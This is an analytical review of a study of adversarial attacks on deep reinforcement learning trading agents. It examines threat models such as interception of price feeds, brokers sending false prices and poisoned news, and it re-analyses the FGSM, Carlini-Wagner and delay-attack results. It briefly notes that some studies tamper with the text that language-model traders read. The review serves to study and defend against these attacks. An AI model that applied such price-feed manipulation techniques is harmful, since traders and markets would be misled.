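In a later abstract of their trading study, Faghan and colleagues add policy imitation as a passive attack, which only gathers information. They describe their attacks as effective but give no figures for this one. Research outside trading has developed the idea further. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains a copy of the opponent together with the attacker in two-player games. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that had learned from demonstrations and found that perturbations often transferred between agents trained with different algorithms.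 Such transfer helps an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained, but the study did not test it on trading agents.

### Weaknesses in retail trading apps

The case that an attack on the data feed is practical begins with Hernandez's study, conducted between mid-2017 and July 2018, of 16 desktop programs, 34 mobile apps and 30 websites from 40 brokers, crypto exchanges and other providers. He warned that someone who controlled part of a network, such as a public Wi-Fi router, could in some circumstances change the prices an app received and mislead its user into trading. Faghan and colleagues apply this possibility to automated agents.

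Faghan and colleagues overstate Hernandez's findings. They report that 64 percent of the reviewed applications used unencrypted channels for logins and trading data, but Hernandez gives this figure for desktop programs alone, nine of which sent some data unencrypted. Only two mobile apps, or 6 percent, did so, and most applications encrypted most of their sensitive data. Faghan and colleagues also describe widespread susceptibility to remote denial of service, but Hernandez's table of medium- and high-risk flaws lists it for just two desktop programs.

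Even if an app encrypts its traffic, it may accept an impostor if it doesn't verify the digital certificate that proves the server's identity. The impostor can then read and alter the data. IOActive, the security company that published Hernandez's study, reports that 11 of the mobile apps, or 32 percent, lacked this check. Some attacks of this kind also require tricking the user into installing a false certificate.

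A few of the findings are closer to automated trading. NinjaTrader, a desktop platform, had an unencrypted interface for automated orders. eSignal, which supplies market data to many trading platforms, sent login details unencrypted, and an attacker could crash its data program by exhausting its memory. But Hernandez tested only the apps and the servers they connect to directly, not the internal systems of exchanges, and stated that his research was not about high-frequency trading. A bot usually gets its prices through a programming interface, which may be better or worse protected than the same company's phone app.

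The findings also date from 2018, and Hernandez reported flaws to the brokers so that they could fix them. *Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of Android apps in general, tested 37,349 apps and found faulty certificate checks that allowed interception in 22.42 percent of them. It traced 41 percent of the flaws to third-party software libraries. It is therefore plausible that some trading apps still have the weakness, but the study doesn't show how many, and it doesn't cover the feeds of brokers, exchanges and data vendors.

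### When the broker sends false prices

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers a trader who receives one-minute stock prices from an online broker. It names three possible attackers: an intruder who alters the data on its way to one trading bot, a dishonest broker who falsifies the data, and a hacker who makes an honest broker unknowingly send false data. The experiments attacked networks that predict price movements, not DQN agents, but both could receive data from the same broker.

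False prices from a broker arrive over a genuine connection, so neither encryption nor a certificate check stops them. The broker can also send them to all its customers at once. A broker can copy an agent more easily than most attackers can, because it knows which prices it sent and which orders came back under the customer's name. It still doesn't know how the agent processes the prices.

Nehemya and colleagues argue that a broker can't be trusted because stock market fraud pays well. That is a motive, but it doesn't show how often brokers falsify data or hackers get into their price feeds. A dishonest broker also runs a considerable risk of being caught, because customers can compare its prices with other brokers' prices, and their orders will go through at market prices that differ from the ones it sent them.

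An attacker with this much access may also have easier ways to make money. Seven mobile apps and three desktop programs in Hernandez's study stored the user's password unencrypted or wrote it to log files. He describes how someone who obtained such a password could log in, sell the user's stocks and transfer the money out. Altering the prices a bot sees is profitable only if the attacker gains from the bot's resulting trades, and a small account's trades are unlikely to move the price of a large stock. According to Nehemya and colleagues, the advantage of altering prices is stealth, since a small alteration looks like an ordinary data error. Stealth matters most to an attacker who can influence many bots for a long time, such as the broker.

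Time is another obstacle. Nehemya and colleagues argue that prices may change before an attacker finishes computing a perturbation, so they prepare one in advance that works on later data. This problem is less serious for the agents that Faghan and colleagues tested, which decide once a minute or once an hour, because a single FGSM step on such a small network should take a tiny fraction of that time.

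### How well exchanges are protected

Ataiefard and Hemmati consider attacks on the data feed infeasible in real trading. They describe the main exchange systems as very safe and "almost unreachable from outside", with no simple way to manipulate the data that trading algorithms receive. Their attacker therefore places orders in a simulated market instead. The victims are actor-critic agents, which use one network to choose actions and another to estimate values.

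They cite no evidence that exchanges are safe, and Hernandez didn't test exchanges' internal systems, so he offers no evidence against it. Even if exchanges are as secure as they say, their conclusion doesn't follow. An exchange can send out accurate prices that an intruder, a broker or malicious software on the trader's computer then alters. The exchange's security prevents tampering at the source, but the attackers Nehemya and colleagues describe act after the data leave the exchange. How well that security protects an agent depends on how many other systems handle the data before the agent receives them.

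### A retail bot and a firm inside the exchange's data center

A private trader's bot might run on a home computer or a rented server and get its prices over the internet from a crypto exchange's public interface. A properly encrypted connection would stop someone on the network from changing the prices but not from delaying them. The bot also depends on the security of the computer and any software the trader has added. Some desktop platforms let users install trading robots and indicators written by strangers, and Hernandez built a harmless-looking indicator that gave an outsider remote access to the computer. With that access, an attacker could alter the agent's data after decryption. An agent that took all its data from one exchange would have no other prices to compare it with.

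Trading firms can instead rent space for their servers inside an exchange's data center (co-location). Prices then reach them over a short private connection rather than through a retail broker or the public internet. An attacker would need to get into the firm or the data center, or have help from someone inside. Ataiefard and Hemmati's claim is much more convincing for such a firm than for a private trader, although this is inferred from the shorter route and has not been measured.

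Delays are easier to cause on the public internet but also easier to notice there. A bot that receives timestamped one-minute bars should notice when one arrives a full minute late, if it checks the timestamps. For a firm that trades within milliseconds, a delay of one step could pass for normal variation, but few outsiders could cause it.

The agents that Faghan and colleagues tested used one-minute and hourly bars, so they are more like the private trader's bot than a co-located system. Successful attacks on them are therefore weak evidence about the fastest trading firms. But both kinds of trader read prices and order books that other people's orders can influence, so even a perfectly secure connection doesn't prevent every attack.

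### News and social media

An agent that reads news or social-media posts can receive false information from people with no access to its connection or computer. Faghan and colleagues include social-media indicators in their threat model, but neither of their agents uses them. According to Hernandez, companies such as StockTwits select and analyze Twitter posts and supply the results to some trading platforms. An agent that reads an average over thousands of posts would be hard to influence with one false message, but a coordinated group of accounts might succeed.

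Text can mislead traders even when nobody intends it to. Hernandez describes how news of security flaws in PGP, an encryption program, led many traders to bet against an unrelated company with the stock symbol PGP. Its share price fell, then recovered. A DQN agent that read only prices would have received accurate data about the fall, but one that also read a sentiment score could have received the false signal before the price moved.

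Language-model trading systems read news, social-media posts or web pages directly. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) and *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) all study attackers who tamper with such text.

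## Tests on a one-minute stock-trading agent

Faghan and colleagues first attacked the simpler of their two agents, which trades a single share using one-minute Russian stock prices from 2015 and 2016. They altered or delayed the newest price bar before the agent read it. They counted how often the altered bars changed the agent's action, and plotted the agent's total reward under both kinds of attack.

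### An environment from a textbook

The trading environment almost certainly comes from Lapan's (2018) programming textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On*. The book uses Russian one-minute prices from the same two years as Faghan and colleagues and describes the bars in nearly the same words. Lapan's agent also holds at most one share and chooses between doing nothing, buying and closing its position. The code in the third edition gives the agent ten bars by default, as Faghan and colleagues do. They say only that they used a simple environment built with OpenAI Gym, a standard toolkit for such tasks, and they don't list the book in their references. They could have worked from the first or second edition, since the second contains the same environment.

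Faghan and colleagues describe the commission as a fixed percentage without giving its size, and they label the agent's actions 0, 1 and 2 without explaining them. In Lapan's code, the commission is 0.1 percent by default, and the actions are doing nothing (0), buying (1) and closing the position (2).

The agent is a teaching example. Lapan formulates the problem "as simply as possible", with prices as the observation, and warns that a complete and profitable strategy can take months to build. An attack that succeeds against this agent may not succeed against a system that a firm has spent months building.

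Faghan and colleagues trained their agent for 100,000 steps and made it explore by adding random noise to the network's weights. Lapan's agent instead explores by taking random actions, whose share falls from 100% to 10% over the first million steps, ten times the length of Faghan and colleagues' entire training. Such short training may have left the agent with rough estimates of each action's value that an attack could easily change, but Faghan and colleagues did not attack a longer-trained agent for comparison.

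### How they altered the bars

The attacks changed only the relative high, low and close of the newest bar, not the nine older bars or the agent's position. For FGSM, Faghan and colleagues started with an ε of 0.0001. If the agent's action stayed the same, they tried up to five larger values, ending at 0.001. They chose this range by testing several small values and judging the altered bars. The altered bars they print are consistent with ε rising in equal steps of 0.00018.

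The prices in a bar have to be consistent with each other, so altered bars that broke this rule were corrected. If FGSM pushed the high below the open, for example, the high was moved back up to the open. In one example, only two of the three attacked prices change, the low and the close, each by about 0.001. The high already equaled the open, and the correction probably canceled the change to it.

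An untargeted attack succeeded if the agent took any action other than its original choice. Targeted attacks aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value, which usually requires the largest change. If an attack failed, or a targeted attack led to an action other than the target, the true bar was restored and the agent took its original action. Only the false bars from successful attacks stayed in the agent's window.

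Faghan and colleagues attacked the agent each minute with a probability of 1, 10, 50 or 100 percent. The complete test had 31,779 steps, about a quarter of the 130,000 bars in Lapan's file of 2016 data for one company, Yandex. They don't say which shares they used.

### How often the action changed

The table gives failures and attempts, followed by the success rate calculated from them.

| Chance of attack | FGSM, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | FGSM, targeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted |
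|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 / 286 (97.9%) | 163 / 329 (50.5%) | 6 / 337 (98.2%) | 294 / 327 (10.1%) |
| 10% | 176 / 3,349 (94.7%) | 1,751 / 3,016 (41.9%) | 191 / 3,148 (93.9%) | 2,915 / 3,135 (7.0%) |
| 50% | 3,329 / 15,818 (79.0%) | 9,358 / 15,979 (41.4%) | 4,666 / 15,905 (70.7%) | 15,291 / 15,882 (3.7%) |
| 100% | 10,778 / 31,779 (66.1%) | 18,716 / 31,779 (41.1%) | 16,000 / 31,779 (49.7%) | 30,779 / 31,779 (3.1%) |

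When attacks were rare, FGSM almost always worked, and it could make the agent choose its lowest-valued action as reliably as any other. Changing three numbers by at most 0.1% was therefore usually enough to raise that action to the top of the agent's ranking. This fits the idea that Q-values lie close together in minute-by-minute trading.

Faghan and colleagues also count how often a targeted attack changed the action but missed the target. With an attack every minute, this happened 5,334 times with FGSM and 9,953 times with Carlini-Wagner. Including the successes, targeted FGSM changed the action in 66.4 percent of attempts, almost exactly the untargeted rate. Targeted Carlini-Wagner changed the action in 34.5 percent, but it produced an action other than the target ten times as often as the target itself.

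### Why the Carlini-Wagner attack did worse

The Carlini-Wagner attack is nominally stronger than FGSM and, unlike FGSM, had no limit on the size of the change. Its poor results probably come from how Faghan and colleagues set it up.

Their limit of 100 steps is a small fraction of what Carlini and Wagner allow. They also started with a low constant, 0.1, and finding a better one takes more rounds of search.

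The corrections may have caused further failures. If the search finds a bar that changes the action but is impossible, the correction replaces it with a different bar, which may no longer change the action. FGSM had the same problem but could be rerun with a larger ε.

A mismatch between the method and the data may matter even more. Carlini and Wagner designed their search for pixels, so it produces only values between 0 and 1. But a relative low is never above zero, and a relative close is negative whenever the price falls during the minute. The search can't produce these negative values, so only the later correction could bring the low back below the open. Faghan and colleagues considered the search's range acceptable because most relative prices lie close to it.

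The printed examples fit this explanation. All ten successful Carlini-Wagner attacks among them start from minutes that closed at their highest price and end in nearly the same bar, with the high and close 0.0002 to 0.0003 above the open and the low either at the open or the same distance below it. A search that returns almost the same flat bar each time changes the agent's action only when that bar happens to do so, and it can't aim for a particular action. Ten selected examples can't establish that the other attempts went the same way, but they are reason enough not to conclude that Carlini-Wagner attacks are weak against trading agents in general.

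### Why frequent attacks failed more often

The success rate of untargeted FGSM fell from 97.9 percent to 66.1 percent as the chance of attack rose from 1 to 100 percent. Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, at about one percentage point even for the 286 attempts at the lowest rate. The rare attacks probably didn't hit easier minutes either, because the minutes were chosen at random. Faghan and colleagues offer no explanation.

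The most plausible cause is that successful attacks change the agent's later inputs. At a 1 percent chance of attack, the nine older bars in the window are nearly always genuine. With an attack every minute and a success rate of two thirds, about six of the nine are false. The next attack then has to change a decision based on a mostly false price history. Such a history is unfamiliar to the agent, so the Q-value of one action may exceed the others by more than usual.

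Wrong trades also change the position and profit that the agent observes. If these trades leave the agent with a large loss, it may favor one action so strongly that slightly altering three prices can't change its decision.

The untargeted Carlini-Wagner results complicate this account. The attack's success rate hardly changed between a 10 percent and a 100 percent chance of attack, although the most frequent attacks left thousands of false bars in the window. The number of false bars alone therefore doesn't determine the success rate. The content of those bars may matter, or the flawed search may have succeeded only in situations that earlier attacks rarely affected. To separate the effect of the false bars from that of the changed position, one test could restore the true bars after every decision but keep the changed position, and another could restore the position but keep the false bars.

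It's unclear how Faghan and colleagues applied the rule of skipping steps at which an earlier false bar has already changed the action, and this could raise or lower the success rates. All four tests with an attack every minute list exactly 31,779 attempts, so the researchers either didn't apply the rule here or counted the skipped minutes as attempts.

### Changed actions, changed trades and lost money

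These counts include action changes that did not affect the trade, such as a switch from waiting to closing when the agent held no stock. Only a switch between buying and closing always changes the trade.

If the action labels match Lapan's, all ten printed examples of targeted attacks end in buying, and eight start from waiting. Buying plausibly has the lowest Q-value, because it costs a commission. But Faghan and colleagues don't print the agent's position, so it may already have held a share in some of these attacks. The proportion of attempts that changed a trade must be between zero and the success rates in the table.

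The paper reports the financial effect of the attacks only in graphs of total reward, without final figures. The reward is measured in percentage points of the share's price and summed over all trades, and the graphs' scales go up to 80. The paper concludes from these graphs that even infrequent attacks reduce the agent's reward.

The commission makes that conclusion plausible. With Lapan's commission of 0.1 percent, an unwanted purchase and the sale that follows cost 0.2 percentage points. If each of the 280 successful attacks at the lowest rate had caused such a round trip, the agent would have lost 56 points in commissions. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the changed actions would not have changed a trade. But making the agent take 280 random wrong actions might do similar damage, so the loss of reward doesn't show that the attacks came at especially harmful moments.

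A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack had by far the lowest success rate, yet the scale on its graph extends down to −20, which suggests that the total reward fell below zero in at least one test. The scales for the other three combinations of method and goal start at 0.

The limit of one share could explain the difference. If the attacker makes the agent choose to buy every minute, the agent buys one share, holds it and pays one commission. If the attacker succeeds only occasionally, the agent may sell after each unwanted purchase and pay two commissions each time. A thousand scattered purchases could then cost more than 15,000 consecutive instructions to buy. Faghan and colleagues would have to report the number of trades in each test to settle this.

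### Acting on the previous minute's bar

In the delay attack, the agent receives the previous minute's bar at each attacked minute. Suppose a share trades steadily at 200 rubles and then jumps to 201 within a minute. The agent still receives the bar from before the jump and waits. When it receives the bar showing the jump a minute later, the price may have changed again, and any order goes through at the new price.

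This attack requires no knowledge of the network, and the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient or invent a price, because the false observation is a genuine bar that arrives late. But in a quiet market, two successive bars may lead to the same action. When the action does change, the attacker can't choose the new one, so the attack is always untargeted.

Faghan and colleagues delayed observations with a probability of 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent. They describe the attack as a delay of the newest bar, which could mean two things. They may have replaced only that bar, so that the previous minute appeared twice in the agent's window and gave it a false price history. Or they may have delayed the whole window, so that the agent received a correct history that ended a minute too early. The two methods could have quite different effects, especially when only some observations, chosen at random,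 are delayed.

The results appear only as curves of total reward, with no count of changed actions. Faghan and colleagues call the effect significant. The scale of this graph also extends to −20, so the total reward of at least one delayed agent probably fell below zero at some point. An attacker with no knowledge of the model may therefore have done as much harm as one who used FGSM with full knowledge of it, but without the underlying figures this is a guess.

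They also give a theoretical reason to expect harm, which is that an action chosen on old data can earn at most as much as the best action for the current minute. But the same limit applies to actions chosen on current data, and an agent that makes mistakes will sometimes do better by acting late. Only measurement can show whether delays hurt a particular agent on average, and by how much.

*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) later examined a different kind of delay, in which an attacker delays the rewards that a Q-learning agent receives during training. Even simple versions of the attack were highly successful at making the agent learn a low-reward policy. A countermeasure failed to stop attackers who delayed the rewards but kept them in order. Because these attacks happen during training, the results don't show how late market data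 would affect a trained agent.

### What a repeat of the experiment would need

The success rates for altered bars apply to an attacker with full knowledge of the network. An attacker with only an imperfect copy would probably succeed less often.

The most important missing comparison is with random changes of the same size. For a fair comparison, these would also need up to six attempts per minute, as in the FGSM tests. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) applied two kinds of random noise and FGSM to a DQN that manages the energy use of electric delivery vehicles, using records of 52 trips. At equal ε, FGSM and its variants reduced the agent's score far more than noise did. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also uses a random baseline for its simulated robot, drawing a random direction and scaling it to a set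 length. Neither result can replace a test on the stock agent, because its inputs and gradients are different.

Faghan and colleagues report results for one trained agent, without repeated runs or error bars. Training the same DQN again from a different random start can produce an agent with noticeably different Q-values and perhaps different weaknesses. Because the attack was attempted many times, the success rates are precise for this network, but they don't show how much success would vary between networks. By comparison, Ataiefard and Hemmati ran their attacks on other kinds of trading agent over 50 simulated trading days per setting, and tested statistically whether rewards differed with and without the attacker.

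Faghan and colleagues also do not say whether the agent had already trained on the prices used to test it. By contrast, Lapan checks the agent's performance every 100,000 steps on both the training prices and prices it has not seen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning agent for trading*, which adapts Lapan's code to bitcoin, by default trains on the first half of 2017 and validates on the second.

The size of the rewards raises some suspicion that the agent was tested on prices it had memorized. If the undisturbed agent earned close to 80 percentage points after commissions in 31,779 minutes, it did remarkably well for a textbook exercise. Memorization would make such a result easier to achieve, although a test that covered several shares might also explain it. A memorizing agent would have more profit to lose than one trading on new prices, so the attacks would appear to reduce profit more than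 they would in real trading.

No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes it along with the same team's later work on policy imitation. According to the survey, attacks prepared on imitated agents significantly reduced the original agents' performance, even when the imitations were built from imperfect or interrupted records of behavior. That would weaken the objection that the attacker needs full knowledge of the network, but the survey doesn't give figures for the reduction, and the evidence comes from the team that ran the original experiment.

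The experiment would be fairly easy to replicate, because the textbook supplies the price data and the environment, and the network is small. Faghan and colleagues publish most of their training settings, but not the code for their attacks. Anyone repeating the experiment would still have to guess the shares, the test dates, the commission and the exact form of the delay.

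## Tests on a TensorTrade agent holding dollars and bitcoin

Faghan and colleagues next attacked a DQN agent that manages a portfolio of dollars and bitcoin, using hourly prices from the start of 2020. They built it with the open-source framework TensorTrade and call it a real-world agent, in contrast to the simple stock-trading agent. They followed the same general rules for these attacks as before, but recorded the agent's net worth (the market value of everything it holds) as well as its reward.

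### What "real-world" means here

A TensorTrade environment consists of interchangeable parts. According to TensorTrade's *Overview*, an action scheme turns the agent's choice into an order, a reward scheme scores each step, an observer prepares the next observation and a stopper ends the run. Faghan and colleagues chose ready-made action and reward schemes and took the price data and starting portfolio from TensorTrade's demonstration.

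They support the label "real-world" by claiming that people use TensorTrade for live trading. The framework was at least designed to allow it. The documentation of TensorTrade (2019) lists components for a simulated exchange, the broker Interactive Brokers and CCXT, a library that connects programs to crypto exchanges. Its front page describes TensorTrade as suitable for "advanced research and production use" but doesn't identify anyone who trades with it. An undated early introduction to TensorTrade warned that the software was still in beta, might contain bugs and should be used with great caution in production.

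The package is now at version 1.0.4, and its page still describes TensorTrade as a library for training, evaluating and deploying agents. A newer introduction mentions building, training and evaluating agents but not deploying them, and raises the question of whether they can beat buying and holding. None of these pages gives an example of someone trading real money with the framework, though some people may well do so.

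The agent is a modified tutorial example that traded only in simulation, using real prices. Its software could be connected to a market, but even proof that people use the software for live trading would reveal little about this agent. Faghan and colleagues don't compare the agent's results with simply keeping the starting portfolio.

### The agent's inputs, orders and starting portfolio

The agent reads three numbers for each of the last 20 hours. The first is the log return, log(Cₜ) − log(Cₜ₋₁), where Cₜ is the closing price of hour t. For small price changes, it nearly equals the fractional change. The other two are MACD and RSI. The observation therefore has 60 numbers, none of which describes the portfolio.

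This agent has 181 actions, compared with the stock agent's three. Its "managed-risk" scheme attaches a stop-loss and a take-profit to every order, according to TensorTrade's *Action Scheme*. These close the trade automatically once the price has moved against it or in its favor by a set percentage. By default, the code of TensorTrade (2019) offers stop-losses of 2, 4 and 6 percent, take-profits of 1, 2 and 3 percent, and ten order sizes from 10 to 100 percent of the available balance. Each combination can be a buy or a sell, which makes 3 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 180 actions, and TensorTrade adds one for doing nothing.

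The code also numbers the actions in a fixed order, which matches every buy and sell label that Faghan and colleagues print. Action 15 spends 80 percent of the dollars on bitcoin, with a stop-loss of 2 percent and a take-profit of 1 percent. Action 46 sells 30 percent of the bitcoin. An order does nothing if the wallet it draws on is empty.

Each run starts with $10,000 and 10 bitcoin. Faghan and colleagues don't print the bitcoin price, but it can be worked out from the indicator values they give for the first two hours of the run. An exponential average over n bars moves 2/(n + 1) of the way to each new price. With settings of 10, 50 and 5 bars, the MACD after the first price change is therefore

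(2/11 − 2/51) × 2/3 = 0.0951

times that change. The printed MACD is 4.199, so the price rose by $44.17. The log return for the same hour is 0.00616, which puts the price before the rise at about $7,150. Repeating the calculation for the next hour gives an MACD of 8.2076, the value in the paper, so the method is evidently right. The starting portfolio was worth about $81,500, and bitcoin made up 88 percent of it.

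Faghan and colleagues list 100 training episodes of 250 hours each, along with 80 "epochs" that they don't explain. If those episodes were all of the training, the agent took 25,000 hourly steps and tried each action only about 138 times on average, so many of its Q-values would be rough estimates.

The test run lasted about 250 hours, or ten and a half days, and started at the beginning of the dataset. The training episodes probably started there too, since they were the same length as the test run. If so, the agent was tested on prices it had already trained on.

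### Untargeted attacks rarely turned a purchase into a sale

For this agent, an untargeted attack succeeds only if it changes the type of action, for example from buying to selling or waiting. An attack that only reduces a purchase from 80 percent of the dollars to 10 percent counts as a failure. Faghan and colleagues chose this stricter rule because they were more interested in changes of type, though they note that other changes also affect performance.

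| Chance of attack | FGSM: attempts | FGSM: type changed | Carlini-Wagner: attempts | Carlini-Wagner: type changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 50% | 123 | 6 | 114 | 4 |
| 100% | 242 | 6 | 246 | 6 |

With an attack every hour, FGSM succeeded 2.5 percent of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack 2.4 percent. On the stock agent, the rates were 66.1 and 41.1 percent, but any change of action counted as a success there. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the stricter rule, because Faghan and colleagues don't report how many untargeted attacks changed only an order's size or its stop-loss and take-profit. When the agent chooses to buy, 89 of the 180 alternatives are also purchases, so an untargeted attack, which only pushes the agent away from its chosen action, may well lead to another purchase.

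They attribute the higher failure rate to the larger number of actions and the smaller number of hours to attack. A shorter run makes the rate less precise but gives no reason for it to be higher. The size of the changes doesn't explain the failures either, because FGSM could change the newest log return by up to 0.03, thirty times the limit for the stock agent's relative prices. In one successful example, the altered input showed a 3 percent fall in an hour when the price had barely moved, and the agent bought instead of selling.

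The Carlini-Wagner attack had a more basic fault, because its usual search, over a range of 0 to 1, doesn't suit these unscaled inputs. Faghan and colleagues instead used a modified version that adds a scaled perturbation to the true values, which they acknowledge is weaker. The nine successful and partly successful examples they print show how weak it was. In all nine, the MACD rises by almost exactly 1 and the RSI by 0.002 or 0.003, regardless of their original values. The log return rises by 0.010 in six of them. In the other three, the same increase would have made a negative log return positive, but the printed value has the expected size with a minus sign.

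The search seems to have gone to the limits of its permitted range and stayed there, so the attack in effect added the same constants each time. A search that responded to the agent's Q-values would have found different changes in different hours. The attack could hardly ever lower an input, even where a lower value would have changed the trade. Its results therefore can't show how well the agent would withstand a proper Carlini-Wagner attack.

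### No targeted attack reached its target

Faghan and colleagues don't state how they picked a target from the 181 actions, but they refer to the method used for the stock agent, which targeted the action with the lowest Q-value. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes exactly the target action. A failed attack counts as a partial success if the agent's action is of the same type as the target, such as a sale of a different size.

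The two rows of published counts for FGSM have almost certainly been swapped. They list 248 attempts at a 10 percent chance of attack and 28 at a 100 percent chance, but a run of about 250 hours should have roughly 25 attempts at the lower rate. The table below corrects this. "Action changed" means that the agent took an action that was neither its original choice nor the target.

| Method and chance of attack | Attempts | Exact target | Partial success | Action changed |
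|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10% | 28 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| FGSM, 50% | 123 | 0 | 122 | 65 |
| FGSM, 100% | 248 | 0 | 230 | 146 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10% | 26 | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50% | 131 | 0 | 127 | 25 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100% | 249 | 0 | 243 | 70 |

All 805 attempts missed the exact target, but 775 count as partial successes. The second figure is misleading because an attack that changes nothing still counts as a partial success if, for example, the target is a sale and the agent was already going to sell. With FGSM every hour, there were 230 partial successes but only 146 changed actions, so at least 84 partial successes left the agent's action unchanged. The same is true of at least 173 of the 243 partial successes with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

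The last column is a better measure of the attacks' influence, provided that Faghan and colleagues counted these changes as they did for the stock agent. By this measure, FGSM changed 59 percent of the actions when it attacked every hour and 32 percent when it attacked in a tenth of the hours. Against the stock agent, by contrast, frequent attacks had a lower success rate. Frequent attacks may have worked better here partly because the false values from partial successes stayed in the window. When almost every attempt is a partial success, attacking every hour soon fills the window with false values, and a decision is easier to change when 20 hours of data are altered than when only one is.

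Targeted FGSM also seems to have had much more influence than untargeted FGSM, which changed the action type only six times. The definitions differ, but the size of the rewards may also have contributed. This agent's total reward is about a hundred million, so its Q-values could differ by thousands or more. If Faghan and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, as is usual for FGSM, the chosen action would have had a probability of practically 1. The untargeted loss would then have been flat and given FGSM no direction, while a targeted loss would still have had a usable gradient. They don't describe their loss in enough detail to confirm this.

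### What the attacks cost in reward and in dollars

Faghan and colleagues plot the differences in total reward and net worth between the attacked agent and the undisturbed control agent. They give no final figures, so the table lists the ranges of the graphs' scales, which show roughly how far the curves went. The labels don't make clear which agent's result was subtracted. The table treats negative values as harm, as Faghan and colleagues do. The percentages give the largest dollar loss as a share of the $81,500 starting portfolio.

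| Attack | Reward difference | Net-worth difference | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | −3 million to +0.5 million | −$250 to +$50 | 0.3% |
| Untargeted Carlini-Wagner | −140 million to 0 | −$20 to +$60 | 0.02% |
| Targeted FGSM | −20 million to 0 | −$2,000 to 0 | 2.5% |
| Targeted Carlini-Wagner | −140 million to 0 | −$1,400 to +$200 | 1.7% |

A loss of 2.5 percent in ten days would matter to any investor, but causing it required an attacker who had full knowledge of the network and could alter the data in any hour. The untargeted attacks caused almost no loss, and under the Carlini-Wagner version the agent's portfolio was at times worth slightly more than the control's.

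The small sums are plausible given how few order types changed and how the orders work. At the starting balance, an unwanted purchase through action 15 costs $8,000, and its stop-loss limits the loss to about $160 plus fees, unless the price jumps past the stop. Unwanted sales can involve much more money, because the agent starts with about $71,500 in bitcoin. Eight of the ten printed examples of targeted attacks end in a sale. If sales were as common among the other changed actions, that could help explain why targeted attacks cost the agent more.

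For the delay attack, Faghan and colleagues plot only total reward, so its cost in dollars is unknown.

### Whether reward hides the damage or exaggerates it

Faghan and colleagues conclude that total reward doesn't necessarily reflect the damage to a portfolio. The targeted attacks give this some support, since FGSM reduced the reward by far less than the Carlini-Wagner attack but cost more money. An owner who monitors only the reward might therefore overlook how much money an attack has cost.

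The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack suggests that reward can also overstate financial damage. It caused one of the two largest losses of reward in the experiment but the smallest change in net worth, a loss of perhaps $20. The stock agent's reward tracks financial gains and losses much more closely, because it is a trading profit.

This agent's reward and net worth need not rise and fall together, because the reward is based on the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. The ratio penalizes large movements in either direction, according to TensorTrade's *Reward Scheme*. Suppose one agent gains 0.1 percent in one hour and 0.3 percent in the next, and another gains nothing and then 0.8 percent. The second earns twice as much, but its Sharpe ratio is 1 and the first agent's is 2. An attack that made trading more erratic could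 therefore lower the reward while raising the profit.

That doesn't explain rewards in the millions. Sharpe ratios are usually small numbers, but they become enormous when returns hardly vary, because the denominator is then close to zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the reward code of TensorTrade (2019) adds 10⁻⁹ to the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is zero, a return of 0.1 percent gives a reward of

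0.001 / 10⁻⁹ = 1,000,000.

Faghan and colleagues describe a version that adds a small number to the numerator too, which makes almost no difference here.

The standard deviation of a single return is always zero. The paper doesn't state how many hours its calculation covers, but a single hour fits the FGSM results well. Each reward would then be about a billion times the hour's return. Losing $250 out of $81,500 would reduce the total reward by about 3.1 million, and losing $2,000 would reduce it by about 25 million. The scales of the two FGSM graphs extend to −3 million and −20 million. If the reward worked this way, it didn't penalize risk, and it followed net worth closely in the FGSM tests.

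The Carlini-Wagner graphs don't fit this formula. A loss of 140 million in reward would correspond to more than $11,000, but untargeted attacks changed net worth by no more than about $60. Suspiciously, the total reward scale in the delay tests, which include the undisturbed agent, also ends at 140 million. The graphs would look like this if the attacked agent's reward had been recorded as zero, because the plotted difference would then be the control's whole reward.

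This explanation is a conjecture based on the scales of the graphs, and checking it would require the code or the hourly rewards. If it is right, the most striking gap between reward and money in the experiment is a recording error and isn't evidence that reward hides or exaggerates damage. The dollar figures don't depend on the reward formula, so they are a better measure of the attacks' effects.

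## What counts as a small change to market data

A change to a photograph can be called small if people do not see it. This test does not suit market data, because traders rarely look at the numbers their agents read. Faghan and colleagues limited themselves to changes that common human or automated checks would not detect immediately. They judged this themselves by comparing the altered and true values, and they report no test with traders or a detection program.

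One can measure a change to market data by its distance in feature space, its size as a percentage of the price, its size relative to the price movement within the bar, or the number of time steps it alters. An attack can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

### Distance in feature space

Each observation is a point in feature space whose coordinates are the agent's inputs, so the size of a change is the distance between the true and altered points. For the stock agent, this distance is easy to interpret because all three attacked features are fractions of the opening price.

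For the bitcoin agent, distance is misleading. At step 105 of the test run, FGSM lowered the log return by 0.03, MACD by 3.0 and RSI by 0.3, which gives a distance of

√(0.03² + 3.0² + 0.3²) = 3.02.

MACD accounts for 99 percent of the squared distance and the log return for 0.01 percent. But a trader would care most about the log return, which now falsely shows a 3 percent fall in an hour. With bitcoin at about $7,200, a price change of only 0.4 percent would move MACD by 3.0.

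For this reason, Faghan and colleagues scaled the change to each feature by hand. They mention that the scaling could instead be based on each feature's distribution. For example, dividing each change by the feature's usual variation would make changes in different features comparable.

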